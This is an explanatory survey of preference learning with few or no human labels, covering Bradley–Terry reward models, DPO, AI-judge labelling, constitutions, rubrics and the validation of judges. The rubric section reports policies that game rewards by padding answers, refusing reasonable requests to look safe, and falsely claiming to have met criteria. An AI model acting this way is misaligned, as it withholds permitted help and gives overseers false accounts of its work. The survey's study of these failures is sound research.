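# Zero-shot and few-shot preference learning with language models: methods and reliability

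## What preference learning is and what changes with few or no labels

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that fits a model to people's choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is in chat assistants built on large language models, which write text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers then train the model to produce more of what the annotators chose. Most of the field calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A preference label is a record of which response someone preferred, and RLHF normally requires many thousands of them. Researchers have also looked for methods that need only a few dozen labels, or none.

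### How a model learns from comparisons

Comparisons became the standard data for preference learning because they are easy to give. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response to copy. It gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. That choice is one label, and it doesn't record the reason for the preference. The correct name, the caution and the extra length could each explain it equally well.

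In the usual pipeline, developers start with a model already trained on good example answers. They have it produce pairs of responses and ask people which response in each pair they prefer. They fit a reward model to these choices, which gives any response a score meant to be higher the more people would prefer it. They then train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to produce responses that score highly.

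A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these predictions, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade.

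Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

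The policy's training then maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × (distance from the starting model), where the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have moved apart. The penalty matters a good deal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the ideal case the result has a simple form:

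new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a seemingly minor error in the reward model can therefore become a large one in the policy.

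Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the same equation backwards. If training multiplies each response's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, then the change in probability reveals the reward:

implicit reward = β × log(new probability / old probability)

A response has a high implicit reward if the trained model is more likely to write it than the starting model was. The equation also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy on the labels, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward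 still ranks wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the longer pipeline on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. This does not establish which is better when labels are scarce. Liu and colleagues read the later theory as favouring a separate reward model when the main concern is getting the most from each label, and DPO when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences.

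### Whose preference

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify whose choices the scores represent. A developer might want to know what most people prefer, what a particular group such as nurses or beginners in statistics prefers, or what one person prefers. Papers easily shift between these targets. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem, ahead of the choice of model.

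Standard training pools preference labels from many people without regard to who gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking differs slightly from what most people prefer.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But A wins only 60% of its comparisons overall, while B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), so a reward model with enough data would rank B first. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour a response that few people object to over one with narrower majority support. They add that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This preprocessing step amounts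 to a different voting rule, and here it would put A first even though people's preferences are the same.

Strength of preference is even harder to recover. If three quarters of users prefer A by one point of reward and the remaining quarter prefer B by four, A wins 55% of comparisons even though B has the higher average reward. Adding more users does not help if each makes only one comparison. Aiyer and Shao (2026) build on this result, which they credit to Gölz and colleagues. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, they prove that repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task solve the problem. The number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that one wants to detect. However, public data contain few repeated comparisons by the same user. The early-2024 release from LM Arena,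 a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Halpern and colleagues report a related limit. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can distinguish these cases, under some conditions on how preferences are structured. This suggests collecting at least two comparisons from each person when the labelling budget is small.

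Limiting the pool to one group still means combining the preferences of people who disagree, with fewer labels to learn from. Learning one person's preferences avoids that problem. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gives each user a separate reward function, whereas standard RLHF uses one for everybody. The remaining problem is the number of labels, since a single person will not supply thousands.

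It is also unclear how much personalisation (adapting responses to one person's preferences instead of pooled ones) adds. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same PRISM labels. One used ordinary DPO on the pooled data. The other also learned a short string of numbers for each user, which was placed before the prompt, and part of its training used a generic string for users not seen in training. When 530 of the original participants tried the models blind two years later, they preferred both to an off-the-shelf model that had general preference training from its maker but none on PRISM. The personalised model did only slightly better than the pooled one. One possible reason, which Kirk and colleagues mention when describing the pooled method, is that people with different tastes also tend to ask different things, so the prompt already contains some information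 about the person.

### Zero-shot and few-shot

Zero-shot preference learning uses no preference labels from the target person or population. Few-shot preference learning uses a small number of labels, demonstrations or answers from them, typically between one and a few dozen. Both terms depend on the target:

| Target | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| What most people prefer | A general instruction, such as "choose the more helpful answer" | A few dozen labels from a sample of the public |
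| What a group prefers | A description of the group, with no labels from its members | A few dozen labels from members |
| What this person prefers | A text about the person, or nothing at all | A handful of this person's own choices, examples or answers |

Only labels from the current user determine whether a method is zero-shot or few-shot. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million artificial preferences from invented users, but the method is still few-shot because a new user supplies only a few choices. A method that uses a thousand labels from other people is still zero-shot for a user who has supplied none.

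When labels are missing, a method needs another source of information about what people prefer. Often this is the model's prior knowledge, since language models are trained on text containing many human opinions about good and bad writing. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) obtained usable labels by asking a language model which of two responses was better. A written description can narrow this down, either as rules for what counts as a good response or as a user profile, a text about a person that goes into the prompt. The remaining source is patterns learned from other users' preferences. If people who like worked examples also tend to dislike long proofs, a new user's answer about worked examples helps predict their answer about long proofs.

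These substitutes fail in different ways. Prior knowledge biases predictions towards a typical person. A description covers only what its writer thought to mention, and a model may misjudge how it applies to a particular case. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave a language model stored facts about each participant and asked it which of two responses that participant would choose. The model was right on 59.6% of the pairs about which people felt strongly, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more popular option. Structure learned from other users helps only if the new user resembles them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) therefore includes experiments on a simulated population with no shared structure, where data from earlier users does not help predict the next user's preferences.

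### How little a few answers carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so eight error-free answers can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user. Singh and colleagues use the same count when they describe N binary choices as an N-bit representation of a person. Eight answers reach that maximum only if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half, and a question that everyone answers the same way adds no information.

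People also make mistakes and change their minds. If an answer is wrong with probability p, information theory limits what it can carry to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

At p = 0.2, each answer carries 0.28 bits. Eight answers carry about 2.2 bits, enough to distinguish four or five kinds of user, compared with 256 if answers were error-free. The fall is steep because nobody knows which answers are wrong, and the chance that all eight are right is only 17%. Distinguishing 256 kinds at this error rate would take at least 29 answers.

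An error rate of 20% fits the results of the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, in which ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each answer were wrong 20% of the time, independently on the two occasions, the expected agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small enough that chance alone would allow an error rate anywhere from about 12% to 31%, so eight answers could provide between just under 1 bit and nearly 4 bits of information. The researchers also chose pairs whose responses differed substantially, so answers about everyday pairs may well be noisier.

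Participants who had called one response "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". By the same calculation, a strong preference carries around 0.38 bits and a slight one around 0.13, so asking people how sure they are is useful. The limit applies only to binary choices. A sentence in the person's own words can carry far more information, and Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

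Whether two bits are enough depends on the choice the system has to make. Puech and colleagues had a tutoring system pick among six teaching styles. If all six were equally likely to suit a new student, finding the right one would take 2.6 bits, slightly more than eight noisy answers supply. If two of the styles suited most students, it would take far fewer. A free-form assistant can respond in far more than six ways, so after eight answers its behavior for that user still comes mostly from the prior, the description or other people's data, and most of its errors will come from those sources too.

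Preference learning with few or no labels involves four tasks that should be done in order. Developers must first obtain labels, either from a language model or by asking the person a few well-chosen questions. They then need to check those labels against a small sample of human judgements, before training builds the labels' errors into a policy. Fitting the labels to an individual makes sense only after that check. Finally, developers need to test the result on the people it is meant for, rather than rely on language models to simulate them. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated participants, the simulation roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models but was much worse at predicting what any one person would choose.

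## Labelling preferences with a prompted model

A developer who has no human comparisons can get preference labels from a prompted judge, a language model that chooses between two responses from written instructions alone, with no training on labels for the task. Lee and colleagues described the procedure in a study first released in 2023. The models they used are old, but the procedure still helps explain later methods, which mostly change what the judge reads and how its choices are used in training.

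### From an instruction to a label

The prompt has up to four parts. It opens with instructions, which might tell the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and should output 1 or 2. A few solved examples may follow. The text and the two candidate responses come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the model's continuation is its verdict. In some versions, the model first writes out its reasons, and the researchers paste these into a second prompt that asks for the verdict.

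They used the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than its written verdict, and rescaled them to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.56 and 0.24 become 0.70 and 0.30, which together form a soft label. A hard label would record only that the first response won, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.99 would give the same label.

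The order of the two responses affects the judge's answer. PaLM 2 L, a 2023 Google model and the largest judge in the study, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest judge did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Lee and colleagues therefore asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a response gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Its label is (0.70 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.575, and the other response gets 0.425. Hard verdicts would contradict each other here, because the judge favored whichever response came first. Averaging gives both responses the same advantage and keeps the slight preference that remains. It can't create a preference from a judge that responds only to position. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, every label is 0.5, and a reward model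 trained on those labels would learn to score all responses alike.

Soft labels need only a small change to the training of the reward model. For the pair above, the loss becomes

−0.575 × log P(A preferred to B) − 0.425 × log P(B preferred to A)

The loss is smallest when the reward model gives A a 57.5% chance of being preferred, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means that A's score is 0.30 points higher than B's. Training on a hard label would keep pushing the two scores further apart.

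In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones but were difficult to get from a judge that reasons first. The judge usually names a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1 and overstate its confidence. They therefore clamped these labels to between 0.40 and 0.60, so that no label trains toward a score difference of more than about 0.41 points between the two responses. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

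### Choosing the prompt and the judge

Lee and colleagues compared prompts by how often the judge's choice matched a human annotator's. They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

| Prompt given to PaLM 2 L | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
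| Short, with reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so many of the differences could be chance. Detailed instructions, which defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, raised agreement by more than that only on summaries. Reasoning raised agreement on all three tasks when the instructions were short. Solved examples raised it on harmlessness but slightly lowered it on the other tasks. Adding eight of them to the detailed instructions cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. The researchers tried ten different examples in case they had picked a bad one, but none beat the prompt without examples. Sampling 16 chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts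 also lowered agreement, from 78.0% to between 76.2% and 72.8%, with the largest fall when the sampling was most random.

The judge's size mattered far more than the prompt's wording. On summaries, the large model agreed with human annotators on 78.0% of pairs, the small one on 73.8% and the extra-small one on 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in the same data, but comparing the large model with them probably overstates its ability, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotator had felt confident. The results about wording come from PaLM 2 and may not hold for a current model, so a developer has to measure them again.

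### What training on the labels achieved

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge's labels replace human ones and the rest of the RLHF pipeline stays the same. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on each kind of label and asked people to rank the responses without ties. Both policies wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the starting model's, and people tend to favour longer responses, so the researchers also estimated the win rates for responses of equal length.

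| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People found no clear difference between the two kinds of label, although length accounted for about half of the apparent gain on summaries. The judge's labels did better on harmlessness. Human raters considered 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

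This parity is surprising because the reward models behind the policies predicted human preferences with different accuracy. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with people on 76.0% of new pairs, while the one trained on the judge's labels agreed on only 67.8%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained two summarisation policies on labels from different prompts. The prompt with detailed instructions and reasoning led to a less accurate reward model than the short prompt (74.2% against 77.9%), yet people preferred its policy in 59% of comparisons, or 55% at equal length. A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is thus a poor guide to how good a policy it will produce, at least over gaps of this size.

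On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers had corrected for length. Adding the judge's labels to human ones brought no benefit over human labels alone. The judge's labels were cheaper, at about $0.06 each against $0.67 for a human label, at 2023 prices and excluding the cost of training annotators.

A developer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score responses during training. In this method, called direct RLAIF, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns them and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8 give an average of 7.1 before rescaling. In the usual pipeline, the reward model learns from the starting model's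 responses and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires a call to the judge for every response in training.

With the extra-small model as judge, people preferred the directly scored summaries to those from the usual pipeline 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. This judge had matched human choices on only 62.7% of pairs, yet even the usual pipeline beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. One likely reason training worked with such an inaccurate judge is that random mistakes cancel out over thousands of labels. Systematic mistakes do not, and finding them takes human judgements.

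### Constitutions and other written principles

The instructions in these experiments included little about what makes a response good. Developers who want more control write down a standard. The oldest form of written standard is a constitution, a list of general principles that applies to every prompt. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used one to replace human labels for harmlessness.

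The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it requests likely to draw out harmful answers. In each of four rounds, the assistant criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned another model on the rewritten answers and had it write two responses to each request. A judge model then compared the two, again using a randomly drawn principle, such as one asking which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both, so the method replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

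Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. But the two sets of labels followed different standards. When the human labels were collected, workers simply picked the more harmless response, which often rewarded evasive answers. For the final test, workers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better description of the goal, regardless of whether a person or a model applied it.

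After too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though they judged it by reading samples.

Anthropic's standard has since grown from 16 short principles into a long document. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the January 2026 version at more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic said when announcing it that Claude models use the constitution to make several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. A label that depends on a judge's reading of a long document is harder to trace than one that comes from a single short principle, which a developer can look up.

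A constitution of either length affects the reward model only through the labels, so changing a principle requires new labels and new training. *RewardAnything* (2025) removes this step by making the principle part of the reward model's input. The model takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, and returns its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. It is trained on many principles, each paired with a ranking that fits it, and receives more reward the closer its own ranking is to that one. A developer can then reverse the ranking of two answers by replacing "be brief" with "explain every step", and the aim is for this to work with principles that never appeared in training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek, trains the reward model to generate the principles as well. Developers then don't have to write them, but what counts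 as good depends on the model's prior knowledge.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the standard for one prompt, or one kind of prompt, into criteria that a judge can check separately. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. In their account, developers choose a constitution's general criteria before they see any prompt, and a rubric adapts such criteria to a particular prompt.

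In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the share of criteria that a response meets. Other methods give each criterion a weight, which is negative for mistakes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) divides by the highest score a response could reach, so that long and short rubrics are comparable:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

For a question from a parent whose young baby has a fever, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the parent to see a doctor, 3 for naming a temperature that counts as a fever, and −4 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. A response that does all three gets (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. If the third criterion were "does not recommend aspirin" and all three counted equally, the same response would get 0.67. Setting the weights therefore requires a person or a model to judge how bad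 an error is.

A language model often writes the rubric that the judge uses. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt from a reference answer, and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge can then check the criteria one by one, or read the whole rubric and give a single score. This method relies heavily on the reference answer to establish what a correct response contains, and a request such as a wedding speech has no equivalent.

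*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists typical faults in rubrics written by models: missing criteria, criteria that mix several qualities, criteria that reward the worse response, and near-duplicates that count one quality several times. Its method, RRD, splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that are redundant or reward the worse response, and gives less weight to those whose scores tend to agree. Training with the resulting rubrics raised a small model's reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubrics. The gains also carried over to two separate benchmarks, which is more useful to know because an increase in the reward a model trains on is weak evidence that people like its responses better.

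*Rubricon* (2026) ran a stricter comparison, training the same model once with RRD's rubrics and once with its own, then grading both versions on new medical questions with expert-written rubrics. The version trained with *Rubricon*'s rubrics scored higher at every stage of training. However, the same judge model did the scoring in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly would have an advantage in both.

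Adding up points is also a crude way to combine verdicts. If nearly every response meets a criterion, meeting it says little about quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing, in which each criterion has a difficulty b and a sharpness a:

P(response meets the criterion) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(quality − b))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, with the criterion in place of a rival response. The method estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts and gives more weight to criteria that separate good responses from weak ones more sharply. It scored 1.7 points higher than standard training across four sets of tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on difficult medical and scientific criteria. It can also select which criteria to check, so it needs fewer calls to the judge. The method assumes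 that the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is not true where users disagree about whether warmth matters more than brevity.

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Many of these projects train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the group's average. When all the responses meet every criterion, they score the same and the policy learns nothing from them. *EvoRubrics* therefore trains a second model alongside the policy to write rubrics that still distinguish between its responses. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the rubric writer to produce criteria that distinguish between acceptable responses and that a policy can't satisfy with templates, keywords or length alone.

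Rubric-trained responses differ from what people want mainly because policies learn tricks that satisfy the rubric. Shan and Shao describe policies that write long answers with little content to look complete, refuse reasonable requests to look safe, or claim to have met a criterion ("I have ensured safety") when they haven't. Shan and Shao present this as their own synthesis of the literature, though it is well established more broadly that policies over-optimise an imperfect reward.

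There is less agreement on how much the choice of judge matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one model with five different judges and found that the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges disagreed strongly did help. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates wrong rewards, but it too describes rubric methods as strongly dependent on the judge. Training could tolerate wrong rewards and still depend on the judge if scattered errors do little harm and consistent ones do a lot.

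Some developers train the judge to apply rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each response against the rubric, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the median score for each criterion. Using the median removes an error made by one model, but not an error that most of them share. The judge in *C2* (2026) also decides whether the rubric is helpful or misleading before using it.

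### Use in current models

Developers report using rubric judgements in several widely used models. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines rewards that a program can check, such as those for mathematics, with rewards from the model's critique of its own open-ended answers. According to Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, a second copy of the model compares pairs of responses against three rubrics, one of which covers the main behaviours that Moonshot wanted. Moonshot first taught the model to judge with a mixture of public and in-house preference data, so the system still used preference labels. Kimi, Moonshot's website for the model, also describes a judge that checks simulated tool-use sessions against rubrics and keeps the good ones as training data.

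*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks no program can check, DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output a single number, which need extensive human annotation. The policy itself now judges responses with the help of rubric-based data, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. DeepSeek claims better performance from a small, varied set of human annotations. This is a developer's account of its own system, and it doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed. A model that grades its own work is also likely to miss errors it doesn't recognise, so the remaining human annotations matter more than their number suggests.

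Shan and Shao add that GLM-5's developers define criteria for chat and role-play, such as expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. They caution that companies only partly document these practices.

### The human input that remains

People still write the standard that the model applies, directly or indirectly. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a wider group should develop such principles in future. Rubrics can require much more writing. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, for which experts had written an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, about 3,000 in total, and trained a model on four fifths of the prompts. Using the judge for the whole run cost around $12, so the experts' time almost certainly cost more.

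A model can also learn to write rubrics from human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for research reports and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The method still needs preference labels to learn what to look for, but the trained model can write rubrics for requests that nobody has labelled.

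Someone must also choose the prompts, and the labels cover only the situations in those prompts. Bai and colleagues began with 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers and had a model generate another 140,335 in the same style. A kind of harm that none of the original writers thought of would probably be rare in the extended set too.

Human labels can also influence the choice of settings. Lee and colleagues generated their training labels with the prompt that had agreed best with human annotators, so their procedure relied on several thousand human judgements per task, although it nominally used none. For harmlessness, the best prompt was few-shot, with two solved examples. A developer with no human labels must choose a prompt without this comparison.

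The last decision is when to stop. In *Autorubric*, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. The number of perfect scores on 81 held-out prompts rose from 21 to 30, but a check with a different judge was inconclusive. Lee and colleagues used a model to compare four candidate versions of each policy. They read about a dozen examples themselves, then paid for roughly 18,000 human ratings of the finished policies. Bai and colleagues trained without human labels for harmlessness, then collected 8,135 human comparisons on harmlessness to find out how well the training had worked.

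## Checking and correcting the labels with a small human sample

A developer can check a judge by having people label a few hundred of the pairs it has already labelled. The sample needs to be drawn at random from the whole set, and the people need to come from the population that the system will serve. The sample shows how often the judge's labels differ from people's and in which direction. The developer can also use it to correct an average, such as a win rate, and sometimes individual labels.

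### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge and a person choose the same response, can look high for a judge with little skill if most pairs have the same answer. Suppose the pairs compare a new system with an old one, and people prefer the new system in 80 of 100 pairs while the judge prefers it in 90. Even if the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

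kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the people agree on 78 of the 100 pairs, kappa is (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.15. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The same 78% would give a kappa of 0.56 if the judge and the people had each chosen the new system half the time.

People often disagree with one another too, so the natural benchmark for a model's agreement with people is how often people agree with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two annotators label each of 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public dialogue data. The annotators could choose either response or neither, and gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*,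 cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% for two other widely used datasets.

A judge that matches people on 63% of such pairs does about as well as a second person would, but a judge could agree with them more often. If two annotators each independently depart from the majority view on 25% of pairs, they agree with each other on 62.5%, while a judge that always gave the majority view would match either of them on 75%. To see whether a judge comes close to that, a developer needs several people to label each pair.

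Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators also rated each response separately, at a different time. An annotator's ratings implied the same preference as their own direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators' choices matched.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then compared the human labels with two kinds of model label, one from zero-shot prompting and one from the models' internal states. The models tended to agree with each other more than the people did. The models' labels correlated moderately with people's choices, but agreed poorly with people about how much better the chosen response was. Few pairs were ambiguous for every kind of annotator, so a developer who sends people only the pairs that models disagree on will miss many that people would disagree on.

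Asking the same judge again is even less informative, because it reveals only random variation, and a judge with a consistent error will repeat it every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100, and had two small models that run on local hardware score each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.275 and 0.340, while the average correlation between two people was 0.967.

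The two judges' scores also correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the people's. LLaMA scored the answers 23 points too high on average. A constant error would cancel when two responses are compared, but the low correlation means that the errors varied from answer to answer. The answers came from a very weak model with 124 million parameters, so the gap may be smaller for stronger judges and better answers.

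### Finding systematic errors

Judges can favour a position, a length or text from their own model family. Position bias is the easiest to test, because developers can swap the order of the responses, as Lee and colleagues did, without any human labels. On 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found that the judge did not choose the same response after the swap 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Inconsistency roughly tripled when the candidate answers were closer in quality, as they are when one model writes them all. Training pairs are usually like this, so a developer should run the test on them instead of relying on a benchmark with easier pairs.

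Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced inconsistency by 16%. People were inconsistent too, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

Testing for length bias requires human labels, because preferring a longer response is not always a mistake. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that wordier responses tended to win in one public dataset and lose in another. The developer should therefore compare how often people and the judge choose the longer response on the same pairs. If people choose it 55% of the time and the judge 70%, the judge prefers longer responses 15 percentage points more often than people do. The developer can also remove the effect of length statistically. When Tiwari did so, LLaMA's correlation with people moved from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364, so length explained little of their disagreement with people.

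A judge's bias towards its own text or that of related models is harder to detect. A high win rate for its own family isn't enough evidence, since those responses may be better. Researchers can test for the bias by taking pairs in which only one response comes from the judge's family and checking whether the judge picks that response more often than people do. If a judge from another developer exceeds the human rate by the same amount, the cause is probably something else, such as a shared preference for polished prose. This bias matters most when a policy grades its own responses, as DeepSeek's does.

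### When judges share their mistakes

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove errors by taking a majority vote among several judges on where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They inserted the same advertisement at the start, early, late or at the end of 258 answers, either marked as sponsored or unmarked. People compared pairs of versions on six criteria, choosing the first, the second or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Eight zero-shot judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict these choices.

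| Judge | Marked ads | Unmarked ads |
|---|---|---|
| Best single zero-shot judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of all eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human preferences | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote did not improve the results, and one likely reason is that the judges had similar biases. People preferred an unmarked advertisement late in the answer and a marked one at the end, but seven of the eight judges preferred both at the end. The order in which the options were presented also affected every judge, and even the most stable one failed the swap test on 24% of comparisons.

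The small trained model did better than all eight, but it learned from about 7,400 human judgements in each condition, far more than a few-shot method would have. Its lead also came largely from ties. On unmarked advertisements where people preferred one version, GPT-5.4 agreed with them slightly more often than the trained model did, but it identified only 3% of the ties, compared with 53% for the trained model. Because Ai and colleagues collected one human label per question, it is unclear how close 55.8% is to the best possible accuracy.

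Voting works well only when judges make different mistakes. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time. If they all made the same errors, it would be right 70% of the time. A standard formula places real panels between these extremes. When k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

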